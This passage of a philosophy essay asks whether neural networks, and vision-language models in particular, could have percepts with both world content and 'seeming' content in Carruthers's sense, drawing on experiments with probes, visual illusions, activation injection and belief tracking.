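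These results may mean that understanding representation helps children see a picture in a new way. But switching from duck to rabbit changes the world content, and children might also need better attention or imagination to make the switch. A three-year-old who sees only a duck may still have a vivid experience of a duck.

Another possible test is to study people who have difficulty with mindreading. Some autistic people find false-belief tests hard, although many pass them. In 1994, Russell Hurlburt, Francesca Happé and Uta Frith gave three adults with Asperger syndrome a device that beeped at random moments, and asked them to record what was in their minds just before each beep. The three adults mostly described visual images. This is good evidence that they had experiences, but not that people can have experiences without mindreading. Someone who can describe their own mental images can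 think about their mental states, and Carruthers's theory requires only a general grasp of experience and a few concepts.

None of these studies isolates the effect of mindreading on whether a percept is conscious. Better samples alone wouldn't solve the problem, because a person who says how something seems to her uses her mindreading system to do so. A two-year-old can say that a tomato is red, but on Carruthers's theory she could do this with a percept that has only world content. If she can't yet say that it seems red, this may show only that she lacks the concept of seeming.

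Researchers can try to avoid relying on reports by measuring brain activity. Sid Kouider and colleagues found in 2013 that babies as young as five months have a late brain response to faces that resembles one that accompanies awareness in adults, though it was weaker and slower in the youngest babies. If the response is a sign of consciousness in babies too, they are conscious long before they understand the is–seems distinction, and dual-content theory is false. But researchers learned to treat the response as a sign of consciousness by studying adults, who can report what they see and whose percepts are available for mindreading. On the view he held in 2000, Carruthers could say that in babies the response shows only that a percept has reached store C.

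Waiting until a child is old enough to describe her earlier experience doesn't help either, because her memory may have a seeming content that the original percept lacked, as with the woman whose link was blocked for a minute.

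## What would make one part of a neural network a consumer of another?

Engineers can attach a new module to a finished artificial visual system and check that every number upstream is unchanged. Researchers can't run a comparable experiment on a child, because they can't add a mindreading system and leave the rest of her mind as it was. The experiment isolates the part of Carruthers's argument that concerns content, since if an upstream state comes to represent something new, only the new consumer can be responsible. It doesn't make it any easier to find out whether there is anything it is like to be in that state.

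A neural network turns an input, such as the pixels of a photograph, into an output, such as a word, through a series of layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit computes a number, its activation, from the activations in the layer before. The network's weights are numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. During training, an algorithm compares the network's outputs with the right answers, expresses the error as a single number called the loss, and repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. Engineers can also freeze part of a network by leaving its weights unchanged while they train the rest.

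In machine learning, people often call any pattern of activations a representation, as *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) points out. Carruthers's argument needs a stricter sense, in which a pattern has a content. In that sense, a network's activations would have dual content if:

1. they had world content finer in grain than any category the network could store and apply again later;
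2. another part of the network could use them directly for judgements about how things appear, as distinct from how things are;
3. being available for those judgements gave them a further content.

Suppose some network's activations have fine-grained world content. Engineers can easily build a part that reads them and outputs words about appearances. It is harder to say whether those outputs are judgements, and whether they give the activations a new content.

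### One vector and two modules

An image encoder is a network that turns pictures into lists of numbers, or vectors. A very simple one might output (0.8, 0.1) when a camera points at a red patch. The difference between the two numbers, 0.7, indicates how reddish the patch is, and their sum, 0.9, indicates how bright it is. An equally bright white patch would give (0.45, 0.45). The encoder's weights are frozen, so the same picture always produces the same vector.

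A first module names the colour. It outputs "red" if the difference is above 0.5 and "white" otherwise. When a red lamp is on, the module receives a signal that raises this threshold to 0.8. A white patch under the red lamp gives (0.8, 0.1), the same as the red patch in daylight, but the module correctly outputs "white" because of the signal.

The engineers now add a second module, which reports how the patch appears. It reads the same vector but has no access to the lamp signal, and it outputs "looks red" whenever the difference is above 0.5. In daylight, the red patch produces "red" and "looks red". Under the lamp, the white patch produces "white" and "looks red". This is the pattern that Carruthers requires of someone who has the concept *seems red*. Adding the module leaves the vector for each picture unchanged.

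According to input-side semantics, the vector's content must also be unchanged, since the same things cause it and it covaries with the same conditions. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) also disregards consumers when it concludes that, if representing is a matter of carrying information, nothing special prevents language models from representing the world.

On inferential-role semantics, the answer depends on whether "looks red" is a judgement. So far it is only a string of letters, since the engineers could make the module output "blip" instead without changing anything else in the network. The output would be more like a judgement if the network could combine it with other information, for instance by inferring from "looks red" and "the lamp is red" that the patch may be white. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) proposes accuracy, coherence, uniformity and use as tests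 for belief-like states in language models. Coherence seems relevant here too, because a network equally ready to output "looks red" and "looks green" for the same patch would probably not be judging how the patch looked.

Even if the engineers supply all of this, a follower of Loar or Dretske can still say that the vector represents only red, and that the second module turns it into a judgement about appearance. This reply is harder to resist in the example because we can see the whole mechanism. The module subtracts one number from another and compares the result with 0.5, and neither step requires the vector to be about anything except the patch.

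On teleosemantics, the vector's content depends on how the second module got its threshold. If an engineer has just set it to 0.5 by hand, the module has no history of past success. But she designed it for a purpose, and some philosophers count design as a source of function. If training set the threshold, the content depends on what the training rewarded.

Carruthers wouldn't think this network was conscious on any of these theories, because the second module has no general understanding of experience. It is a consumer of the vector but not a mindreading system. But anyone who denies that the vector has a second content here has to explain what a more sophisticated consumer would add.

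### A probe that only the experimenter reads

Researchers often study a network with a probe, a small classifier that they train to predict some property from the network's activations. A researcher could record the encoder's vectors for many pictures, pair each vector with the right answer, train the probe on some of the pairs and test it on the others. Her probe might make the same calculation as the second module. But its output would go to her screen, and the network would behave the same if she had never trained the probe.

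A successful probe shows that the activations carry information about the property. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, measures this by mutual information, the amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another:

I(X, Y) = H(X) − H(X|Y)

Here H(X) is the uncertainty about X, measured in bits, and H(X|Y) is the uncertainty that remains once Y is known. Suppose the camera sees ten patches, five red and five white, and one of the white ones is under the red lamp. Without the vector, the uncertainty about a patch's colour is 1 bit. Six patches give the reddish vector, and five of those six are red, so an average uncertainty of 0.39 bits remains. The vector therefore carries 0.61 bits of information about colour. It carries 0.97 bits about whether the patch looks red to the encoder, which is all the uncertainty there was, because the vector determines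 the answer.

So the vector carried more information about how patches look than about what colour they are, even before the engineers added the second module. Carruthers agrees that information isn't enough for content, which is why his theory also requires a consumer. If information were enough, the frozen encoder would have had a seeming content all along, and so would an ordinary camera.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) gives a more general reason to be cautious about probes. Language models turn each word of a sentence into a vector that reflects its context. Under a mild assumption, these vectors carry exactly as much information about the sentence's grammar as the sentence itself does, because processing an input can only make the information in it easier to use, not add to it.

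*Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates four questions that people often conflate: whether an internal state carries information, whether that information is useful for the system's goals, whether it is in a usable format, and whether the system uses it. For example, the signals that leave the retina carry information about which object a person is looking at, but the brain has to process them extensively before it can act on that information. Researchers often treat information as usable if a linear probe, which computes a weighted sum of activations, can find it, but the network may still not use it.

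Yetman explains that researchers prefer small, simple probes because a powerful one might extract something that the rest of the network never could, just as a clever friend might solve a scavenger hunt that has defeated you. But a simple probe's failure doesn't show much, since the network may be able to do things that the probe can't. A probe that succeeds may also have found a different property that usually accompanies the intended one. This happened with probes for truth, which did badly on negated sentences.

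The second module belongs to the network and the probe does not, but this seems a weak reason to think the module has a better claim to be a consumer. The module's output, like the probe's, leaves the network at once, and nothing inside depends on it. The engineers could turn either one into the other by redrawing a line on a diagram, and it is hard to believe that a state's content could depend on where they draw it.

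### Making the network depend on the appearance

Suppose instead that the second module's output feeds into later processing. When the first module outputs "white" and the second outputs "looks red", the network switches on a white lamp and takes another picture. Without the second module, it would no longer make this check. The module now does what an understanding of appearances might have done for the ancestor with the fruit at sunset.

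To test whether a network depends on some information in this way, researchers change the activations and observe the effect. Baker and colleagues give an example from neuroscience. Many parts of a monkey's visual system carry information about which way a field of dots is moving, but scientists have good reason to say that one area represents the motion, because changing the activity there changes the monkey's decisions.

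In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding says that such a test should reduce the information that the activations carry about one property and leave the rest of their information intact. In the example, a researcher could change (0.8, 0.1) to (0.7, 0.2). The difference would then be 0.5, on the borderline between looking red and looking white, but the sum would still be 0.9, so the information about brightness would be preserved. Changing the activations to (0, 0) would destroy both kinds of information, and the researcher couldn't tell which loss had caused the effect.

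Harding adds that the output should get worse in the expected way. Suppose a language model has to choose the verb after "the man with the children", and gives "is" a probability of 99 per cent and "are" 1 per cent. If a researcher removes the information about whether the subject is singular, the probabilities should move towards 50 per cent each. If the model switched to "was" instead, its performance might be worse, but this wouldn't show that it had been using that information.

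Harding also requires the change to work against every plausible probe, because nobody knows in advance how the later layers read the activations. In practice, researchers can only try several probes.

Harding agrees with Carruthers that a single vehicle can have several contents, which is why she is careful to leave other information intact. But her test can't separate the two contents that Carruthers needs. The vector's information about what colour the patch is and its information about how the patch looks both lie in the difference between the two numbers, so a researcher can't remove the second and leave the first. Harding says that in some cases of this kind there may be no fact about which of two properties the activations represent.

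She also says we could make progress by testing the network on inputs that have one of the two properties but not the other, such as the white patch under the red lamp. The naming module and the appearance module give different outputs for the same vector in that case, which shows that they use it differently, but not that it has a different meaning for each.

### Whether an appearance meets the published criteria

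Nicholas Shea argued in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018) that a system's states are representations when they relate to the world in ways the system can exploit and internal processes use them to perform a task. From this and similar theories, Harding takes three criteria for when activations represent a property: the activations must carry information about the property, the system must use that information for its task, and it must be possible for the activations to misrepresent the property.

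She also has a test for misrepresentation, in which the researcher changes the activations to what they should have been and checks whether the output improves. Suppose the lamp signal fails and the first module outputs "red" for the white patch under the lamp. If changing the vector from (0.8, 0.1) to (0.45, 0.45) makes the module output "white", the original vector misrepresented the colour of the patch.

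She can't do the same for how the patch appears to the network. If the vector is (0.8, 0.1), that is how the patch appears, and changing the vector would change the appearance instead of correcting a mistake about it. So the proposed seeming content fails Harding's criterion of misrepresentation. This doesn't refute Carruthers, because Harding treats her criteria as building blocks for a theory and not as strict requirements. But the earlier worry about a content that is never false applies to the network too.

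Yetman's criteria are more favourable to him. According to Yetman, an internal state represents a feature if:

- it carries information about the feature;
- the system can exploit this information;
- doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, meaning behaviour that small changes in the circumstances don't disrupt;
- the state plays a causal role in the mechanism that produces this behaviour.

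Yetman doesn't require the possibility of misrepresentation, and points out that knowledge represents things even though nobody can know something false. The last two conditions prevent everything from representing everything. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink the printer had, but nobody who navigates with it does anything related to the ink, so it represents only the streets.

Before the engineers added the second module, the vector's information about appearances was like the map's information about ink. With the module in place, the network outputs "looks red" in daylight and under the lamp, and it checks again when appearance and colour conflict. The vector causes both behaviours. All four conditions seem to hold, and Yetman regards them as jointly sufficient. This is the best support Carruthers could get from recent work on networks, because here a new consumer can give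 an old state new content without changing the state.

However, this second content may be world content rather than content about the network. Whenever the patch appears red to the encoder, reddish light is reaching the camera, so the second module's behaviour would fit equally well with the vector representing this light.

To distinguish the two, suppose a researcher covers the camera and sets the encoder's output to (0.8, 0.1) by hand. The second module outputs "looks red". The vector is wrong if it represents reddish light, but right if it represents how things appear to the network. The network's behaviour alone doesn't determine which description is correct, so a defender of seeming content needs some standard for when the output "looks red" is a success. Training might provide one.

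### What training selects for

Training looks like a promising source of functions. A network's weights have their values because those values helped to reduce the loss, much as hearts have their form because earlier hearts pumped blood. Harding observes that an artificial system's task is easier to specify than a biological one's, since engineers write down what the system should optimise. Shea counts learning, along with natural selection, among the processes that stabilise useful behaviour. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) reports Shea's view that Swampman's states would have no settled content at first but could acquire it as he learned from feedback. If Shea is right, a network doesn't need ancestors for its states to have content.

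Teleosemantics needs an explanation of why a state is there in terms of what it does, and training provides one even if it isn't really selection. In natural selection, variants arise and most die out, whereas the usual training algorithm uses each error to calculate how to adjust every weight. Engineers also select among whole networks, since, as Harding notes, the less successful ones soon fall out of use.

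It is harder to say what the training selects *for*. That depends on where the engineers get the right answers they use to train the second module.

| Source of the right answers | What the output has to match | Is "looks red" correct with the camera covered? |
|---|---|---|
| People who say how the patch looks to them | how it looks to people | No |
| A meter beside the camera | the light | No |
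| A program that reads the encoder's vector | the encoder's own state | Yes |

Training would reward the module for matching the network's own states only if engineers used the program, and they would be more likely to use people's reports. A network could therefore become very good at describing appearances without any part of it acquiring the function of reporting how things appear to the network itself.

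If the three sources agree on every picture in the training set, the training doesn't favour any one of these functions over the others. This resembles Fodor's complaint about the frog and the fly, which *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) discusses in connection with AI. Engineers can address the problem by adding pictures on which the sources disagree, though nobody can do the equivalent for frogs.

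Philosophers have had a related dispute about language models. During their main training, these networks learn to predict the next piece of a text. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) argues that this doesn't give their states functions that involve the world, since engineers could train a model in the same way on an artificial language that nobody had given a meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, think that further training on people's ratings of a model's answers can supply such functions. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* replies that most of what makes the models impressive comes from the main training. That may be true, but a short period of later training could still give a new function to abilities the model already had.

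Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that sensory input, such as an image encoder gets from its camera, is enough to avoid this problem. They imagine a device that records everything millions of people see, hear and do, and a network that learns to predict the next few seconds of such a recording. The network would have rich sensory data, but its task would still be to predict recordings, so it wouldn't automatically represent the things the people had encountered. Similarly, a network that learns to continue people's descriptions of how things look has the task of matching descriptions.

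Another question is when a function begins. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) objects that teleosemantics explains what a state represents in a system that already uses its states in an organised way, but not how such use first arises. When the engineers connect the second module, its weights and outputs are random. After enough training it has a function, but it does not clearly acquire one at any single step. This is a difficulty if consciousness depends on that function and is all or nothing.

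### An encoder that someone else trained

Engineers who want a language model to answer questions about pictures often freeze an existing image encoder and train a small module to connect the two. The encoder may come from a network trained to tell whether a caption belonged to a picture. That training ended before the language model received any of the encoder's vectors, so helping the language model played no part in setting the encoder's weights. Someone who thinks, as Millikan does, that producers and consumers must have adapted to each other therefore has a good reason to deny that the encoder has the function of serving the language model. The same difficulty arises for the claim that human colour vision has the function of serving mindreading.

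But old parts can acquire new functions. Baker and colleagues mention a brain area that may have evolved to represent faces and objects and now helps people read. They say a network's internal states can also take on new roles when engineers train the network for a new task. The engineers also chose this encoder because it works well with the language model, and would replace it if it didn't. Similarly, a stone has the function of holding a door open if someone keeps it there for that purpose, even though nobody shaped it.

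The encoder as a whole, then, seems to have the function of serving the language model. But this doesn't give its vectors a seeming content. The engineers keep the encoder because it helps the language model answer questions about what is in the picture, and it could do this even if its vectors represented only what is in the picture. For the vectors to represent how things appear to the system, the system would have to benefit from being right about its own states.

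The difference between teleosemantics and inferential-role semantics is clearest when the parts have no shared history. Baker and colleagues describe stitching, in which researchers feed the activations of one network into the later layers of another. If the second network still performs well, they conclude that the two have compatible representations. According to inferential-role semantics, the transplanted activations could have content in the second network immediately, because its later layers are ready to use them, whereas according to teleosemantics, any content they have at that moment must come from the two networks' separate histories.

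Engineers could give the encoder a suitable history by unfreezing it and training it together with both modules. The encoder would then adapt to the module that reports appearances, as Millikan's theory requires, but its vectors would probably change too. The red patch in daylight might now give (0.9, 0.9) and the white patch under the lamp (0.9, 0.1). The first number would track how reddish the light is, and the second would track the colour of the surface. An input-side theorist can easily explain any new content, because the vectors covary with different things. The appearance would also have its own number, so this would no longer be an example of one state with two contents.

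The engineers could still run the experiment in reverse. After the joint training, they could freeze the encoder and remove the module that reports appearances, which would leave the vectors unchanged. According to inferential-role semantics, the vectors would immediately lose any seeming content they owed to the module. According to teleosemantics, the vectors could keep that content, as a diseased heart keeps its function, even though no part of the network could use them to report an appearance again.

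## Do present networks use their internal states as appearances?

Like the imaginary network with the camera and the red lamp, real vision-language models, which join an image encoder to a language model, answer questions about how things look. If shown a photograph of a white wall under a red lamp, such a model may well answer that the wall is white but looks red.

This answer wouldn't be enough for dual-content theory, which requires some system inside the model to take a perceptual state as input and treat it as an appearance that may mislead. The answer "looks red" must also come from that state, not from general knowledge about how things look to people. A woman blind from birth can say that a white wall looks red under a red lamp, because people have told her. Language models learn from human writing, so they could have learned this the same way. They could also work out from the wording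 of a question which answer the questioner expects.

The experiments so far don't show that any model uses its perceptual states as appearances. Some models distinguish "is" from "looks" quite well, and at least one can sometimes report on activations that researchers have changed, but none of these experiments shows a model doing both with the same state. Even a model that did both would be phenomenally conscious only if dual-content theory were true, and Carruthers himself has abandoned it.

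### "Is" and "looks" questions about illusions

In the Ebbinghaus illusion, a circle surrounded by small circles looks bigger than a circle of the same size surrounded by large ones. In *Do Large Vision-Language Models Distinguish between the Actual and Apparent Features*, Shinozaki, Doi and colleagues (2025) asked models separately which circle is bigger and which appears bigger. They used 14 types of illusion and drew a fake version of each picture, in which the circle that looks bigger really is bigger.

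GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for 75 per cent of the genuine illusions, Claude 3.5 for 61 per cent, and people for 62.5 per cent. The researchers then showed each model the fake versions of the illusions it had got right. GPT-4o answered both questions correctly for only 14 per cent of these and Claude 3.5 for none, whereas people made no mistakes. The models usually said that the circles appeared different but were the same size, which is what people write about the genuine illusion. So the models' good results on genuine illusions probably came from knowing about illusions.

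This may not explain every mistake. Claude 3.5 did almost as badly when the researchers removed the surrounding circles and other misleading elements from the fake illusions, so it may also have had trouble comparing the shapes.

Ullman (2024), in *The Illusion-Illusion*, had already found that models report illusions in pictures that contain none. One of his pictures showed an ordinary duck's head in the style of the duck–rabbit drawing. GPT-4o, Claude 3 and Gemini Pro treated most of the lookalike pictures as illusions, and nearly all of them when he called each picture a visual illusion in the question.

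Later models had the same problem. *Do VLMs Perceive or Recall?* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 27 illusions and counted an answer as correct only if the model also answered the opposite question correctly. GPT-5 scored 92 per cent on the usual versions but 4 per cent on versions altered to reverse the right answer. When the researchers removed the elements that cause the illusion, it scored 97 and 52 per cent respectively, so difficulty with the visual comparison explains only part of the drop.

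Sun and colleagues also told GPT-5 to ignore what it knew and compare the shapes carefully. Its score on altered size illusions rose by 64 percentage points, while its score on the usual versions fell by 84. So the model had usable visual information about the altered pictures but normally didn't rely on it. Although these questions were all about how things are, the results show how easily a model can give a good answer about a picture without using its visual state.

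The best evidence that models can distinguish how things are from how they look comes from *Classical visual illusions in vision-language models under an instruction ladder* (Watanabe, 2026). Watanabe made 300 new drawings of 25 illusions and collected 460,800 answers from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Haiku 5.5. Some drawings reversed the misleading elements, so that the other of two circles, for example, should look bigger, and others left them out.

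When Watanabe asked which circle was actually bigger, Sonnet gave the illusory answer less than 1 per cent of the time. When he told the models that the circles were equal and asked which looked bigger, they gave the illusory answer 71 to 89 per cent of the time, depending on the model and whether it could reason before answering. This resembles human vision, in which the circles still look different to someone who has measured them.

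The reversed drawings show that Sonnet wasn't simply recalling a fixed answer. With reasoning allowed, when Sonnet chose a side after learning the truth, it chose the one favoured by the misleading elements 85 per cent of the time, and these elements had a clear effect for 16 of the 25 illusions.

Watanabe also falsely told the models that the circle that should look smaller was slightly bigger, then asked which looked bigger. On the illusions, most answers that chose a side still matched the illusion. On drawings without misleading elements, Sonnet usually chose whichever side he had said was bigger. So the wording of the question can't explain the drawing's strong influence on Sonnet's answers.

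However, Watanabe accepts that the models may have learned how people describe such figures. A model could correctly represent a circle among small circles and apply the rule that people see such a circle as bigger. It would then also give the right answer for a reversed drawing. It would use its visual state to find out what is in the drawing, without treating that state as a misleading appearance.

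Some of the control drawings suggest that the models use knowledge of this kind. In the Kanizsa triangle, people look at three discs with missing wedges and see a triangle between them that isn't drawn. Watanabe turned the wedges outwards, which should stop people seeing the triangle, but the models still reported it 90 to 100 per cent of the time. In a check before the main experiment, the summaries of the models' reasoning included the illusion's name and usual answer before the models' own answer.

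### Misleading light

Pictures with misleading light are closer to the white wall example. Mao, Tang and Suhr (2024), in *Evaluating Model Perception of Color Illusions in Photorealistic Scenes*, put coloured filters over photographs so that no red pixels remained. An athlete's uniform still looks red to people, because they allow for the filter. The researchers asked models for the uniform's colour "based on pixel values" or "based on human perception".

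At first, the wording of the question made little difference. On the filtered photographs, the model LLaVA-1.5 gave the human answer 68 per cent of the time when asked about pixels and 65 per cent when asked about human perception. After training on examples of both kinds of answer, it gave the human answer 24 per cent of the time for pixels and 82 per cent for human perception.

This training can't show that the model uses its own states as appearances, because people supplied the right answers to the questions about perception and the model learned to match how things look to them. The comparison also differs from Carruthers's because, with the filter, people who say that the uniform is red are right about the uniform, and the pixels are misleading.

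Mao and colleagues also trained purely visual networks, with no language component, to identify the darker of two rectangles. The training pictures contained no illusions. The networks were over 95 per cent accurate on new pictures without illusions but less accurate on illusions. Their mistakes could not have come from human writing. But the result shows only that a network can misrepresent brightness, because these networks gave one judgement about each picture and had no separate output for how it looked.

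*AppCon-Bench* (Jimenez-Navarro, Serrano and Masia, 2026) compared 12 models with 420 people on computer-generated pictures of objects in different materials, shapes and lighting. In one task, both chose which of two objects had the same material as a third. When only the lighting differed, Qwen3.8-27B was right 80 per cent of the time and people 77 per cent. When only the shape differed, the model was right 74 per cent of the time and people 83 per cent.

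Recognising a material in different light doesn't require understanding appearances. The imaginary network's first module could already classify the white patch as white under the red lamp.

Another task came closer to testing the is–seems distinction. The researchers showed two objects and asked whether they were made of the same material, then which looked glossier. Two objects can be made of the same material while one looks glossier because of the light. Several of the larger models did better than people on the material question, and the best models' judgements of gloss varied with the lighting in roughly the way people's did.

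The models' training data is unlikely to include descriptions of these new pictures. But the models could have learned that people call things with bright, sharp highlights glossy, and then detected such highlights in the pictures. Their answers about gloss therefore don't show whether they are reporting how the object looks to them or predicting how people would describe it.

### Reporting activations that researchers have changed

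In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Jack Lindsey changed models' activations to test whether the models' reports about themselves depended on those activations. For example, he recorded a model's activations while it processed text in capital letters and subtracted its activations for a control text. He then added the difference to the model's activations on another occasion and asked whether it detected an injected "thought".

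*Did I See It or Think It?* (Khezresmaeilzadeh, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the most capable Claude models detected and named about 20 per cent of the concepts Lindsey injected, and almost never reported one when he had injected none. Lindsey stresses that a model could say it had noticed something before its own output gave it any clue to the concept. The model also couldn't have got the concept from the prompt, which was the same whatever he injected.

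Later researchers disputed what some of these answers show. Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues cite two studies, by Ely Hahami and colleagues and by Harvey Lederman and Kyle Mahowald, which found that an injection may just make a model more likely to answer "yes". They also cite Theia Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who found that a model's activations can register an injection even when the model answers "no". So neither answer is good evidence of whether the model has recognised anything.

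In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026), Uzay Macar, Lindsey and their colleagues required the model to report a thought rather than an object. "I detect a dog" didn't count, because it suggests that the model has detected an actual dog. This rule is sensible, but the experiment was text-only, so there was no picture in which the model might have seen a dog.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues therefore gave the test to six vision-language models. They injected a concept by changing the activations at a given position like this:

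h′ = h + α‖h‖v

Here h is the original vector of activations, ‖h‖ is its length, v is a vector of length 1 in the direction of the concept, and α sets the strength. With α = 0.2, the added vector is a fifth as long as the original.

In the main experiment, researchers injected a concept while a model wrote its answer. The model was shown a plain grey picture and asked what it saw, whether it had an injected thought, and what the thought was. One model, Gemma-3-27B, named the concept as a thought, without also claiming to see it, for 35 per cent of 150 concepts. It reported an injection in only 3 of the 972 trials that had none.

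The researchers tested whether the injection just made the model more likely to say the word. When they asked for the first word that came to mind, without mentioning thoughts, the model gave the injected word only 3 per cent of the time. The injections also never made it answer yes to any of 100 unrelated questions whose correct answer was no. These checks, together with the fixed picture and prompt, make it hard to explain the result by human writing or by inference from the question. None of the other five models clearly passed these checks.

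Gemma-3-27B was much less reliable at identifying where the concept came from. When the picture showed some other object, it correctly reported the injected thought only 3 per cent of the time. With α = 0.4, it reported seeing the concept in the grey picture in 51 per cent of trials. It never reported an injection when asked about that before being asked what was in the picture. With another wording, it reported injected thoughts for 93 per cent of ordinary pictures, such as "loyalty" for a picture of a dog.

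Some of the model's reports depend on its internal states, but the evidence that it has a general understanding of those states is weak. Carruthers's theory is also about percepts, and an injected thought is not a percept.

### Tracking what a character sees or believes

A network might be better at distinguishing appearance from reality for someone else than for itself. *Vision Language Models See What You Want But Not What You See* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports that models did well at understanding people's intentions but worse at taking their visual perspective. Other researchers have studied language models' activations to find out how the models keep beliefs apart from facts.

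Steele, Wen and Han (2026), in *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot*, gave models short texts such as "Anna believes the cup is blue. In reality the cup is red." The models had to complete a sentence about either what Anna thinks or what is true. The researchers copied small parts of the activations from one text to another to find which ones controlled the answers.

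They found two parts with different jobs. One, which they call the value slot, holds the colour. When they copied a different colour into it, the answer changed whether the question was about Anna's belief or about reality. A slot they found using one kind of question kept 87 to 95 per cent of its effect on the other kind. The other part, which they call a router, selects whether the model answers with Anna's colour or the real one. Copying the router from another text switched the answer in every test case, without bringing over that text's colour. When they removed the router for beliefs from the model OLMo-2-7B, the model's accuracy on belief questions fell from 96 per cent to zero.

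Sometimes the model has to infer a character's belief from what the character saw. If Carol sees Anna paint the cup blue but doesn't see Ben paint it red, she should think it is blue. When the researchers changed which painter Carol saw, Qwen2.5-7B's answer changed in 99 per cent of cases. According to Steele and colleagues, *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (Prakash et al., 2025) had already explained part of this process. When asked about a belief, the model looks back at the earlier description of the character's action, and what the character could see determines what the model retrieves.

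A model might seem to track beliefs just by repeating the last colour in the text, or the only one. Steele and colleagues excluded this by varying the order of the sentences and including two colours. But they didn't try to exclude inference from the prompt, which is how the model is supposed to solve the task. The text contains all the information needed about what Carol saw.

The models in these experiments never had to apply the distinction to a visual state of their own. Researchers could test whether a vision-language model does this by using stories about Anna to find its router, then asking the model about a picture of the white wall under the red lamp. If the router also switched the answer between "white" and "red", the model might be treating its own view as another point of view that can be wrong.

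If appearances worked like Anna's beliefs, "looks" would come from the system that uses the visual state, not from the state itself. That might support Tye better than Carruthers.

Steele and colleagues also found that they could use a probe to tell with perfect accuracy whether a colour word came from the sentence about belief or the one about reality. But the model doesn't use the slot to choose between the two, so successfully probing a visual state for appearances wouldn't be enough to show that a network uses the state as an appearance.

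### Changing the percept while the picture stays the same

A better experiment would change a model's visual state without changing the picture or the text. Suppose researchers show a vision-language model a photograph of a white card, with text saying the card is white and that several people saw a white card in the photograph. The researchers then shift the activations that represent the card towards those that red things normally cause. They ask what colour the card is, how it would look to a person, and how it looks to the model. They also ask what colour snow is, to check whether the change just makes the model say "red" more often.

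| Possible explanation | Card's colour | How it looks to a person | How it looks to the model | Colour of snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model uses the state as an appearance | White | White | Red | White |
| It relies on the text and on what people usually say | White | White | White | White |
| It takes the state as showing how things are | Red | Red | Red | White |
| The change makes the word "red" likelier | Red | Red | Red | Red |

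Predicting human descriptions might explain Watanabe's results, and the question about other people helps test that explanation. It would not account for a model answering that the card looks red to it but white to everyone else, whereas that answer would make sense if the model used its own visual state as an appearance, since only its state has changed.

The researchers would need to repeat the experiment with other colours. If they shift the activations towards green, the model's answer about how the card looks should change to "green" while its answer about the card's real colour stays the same. They should also try random changes of the same size, in case any disturbance makes the model say that the card looks odd. They should not train the model on the test beforehand, since it might learn to detect some side effect of the change.

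The pattern in the first row would be good evidence that the model treats a visual state as an appearance that may mislead. It wouldn't prove that the state has a seeming content, because a follower of Dretske could still explain the answers without one.

Khezresmaeilzadeh and colleagues came close to this experiment when they injected concepts into the activations that represent the picture, using directions derived from other pictures. With a plain grey picture, Gemma-3-27B then reported seeing the object in 47 to 49 per cent of trials and reported an injected thought in at most 2 per cent. When the changes to the same activations were random, it reported an injection in up to 46 per cent of trials but couldn't name a concept. So the model could sometimes detect a disturbance in its visual state, but it generally treated a meaningful change as something in the picture.

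This isn't necessarily a failure. If researchers made the woman in the kitchen hallucinate a second tomato, she too would probably say she saw it. The relevant test is whether she could still say "it looks as if there are two" after her guest convinced her that there was only one.

In another experiment, the researchers used 108 ordinary photographs and injected an object that wasn't in them. The model's one-sentence captions mentioned the injected object for 87 per cent of the photographs, and for none without the injection. It described pizzas in a photograph of a zebra, for example. But when the researchers asked directly whether the object was in the image, the model said yes for only 12 to 19 per cent, compared with 7 per cent without an injection. Injecting an unrelated object or a random direction raised the share of yes answers by about as much.

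The same change to the visual state therefore had a large effect on one kind of answer and a small effect on another. This is a little like someone saying that the wall looks red but denying that it is red. However, a caption that mentions pizzas is a claim about what is in the photograph, not about how the photograph looks. The researchers also gave the model no independent evidence that the pizzas weren't there, so its "no" doesn't show that it had judged its visual state misleading.
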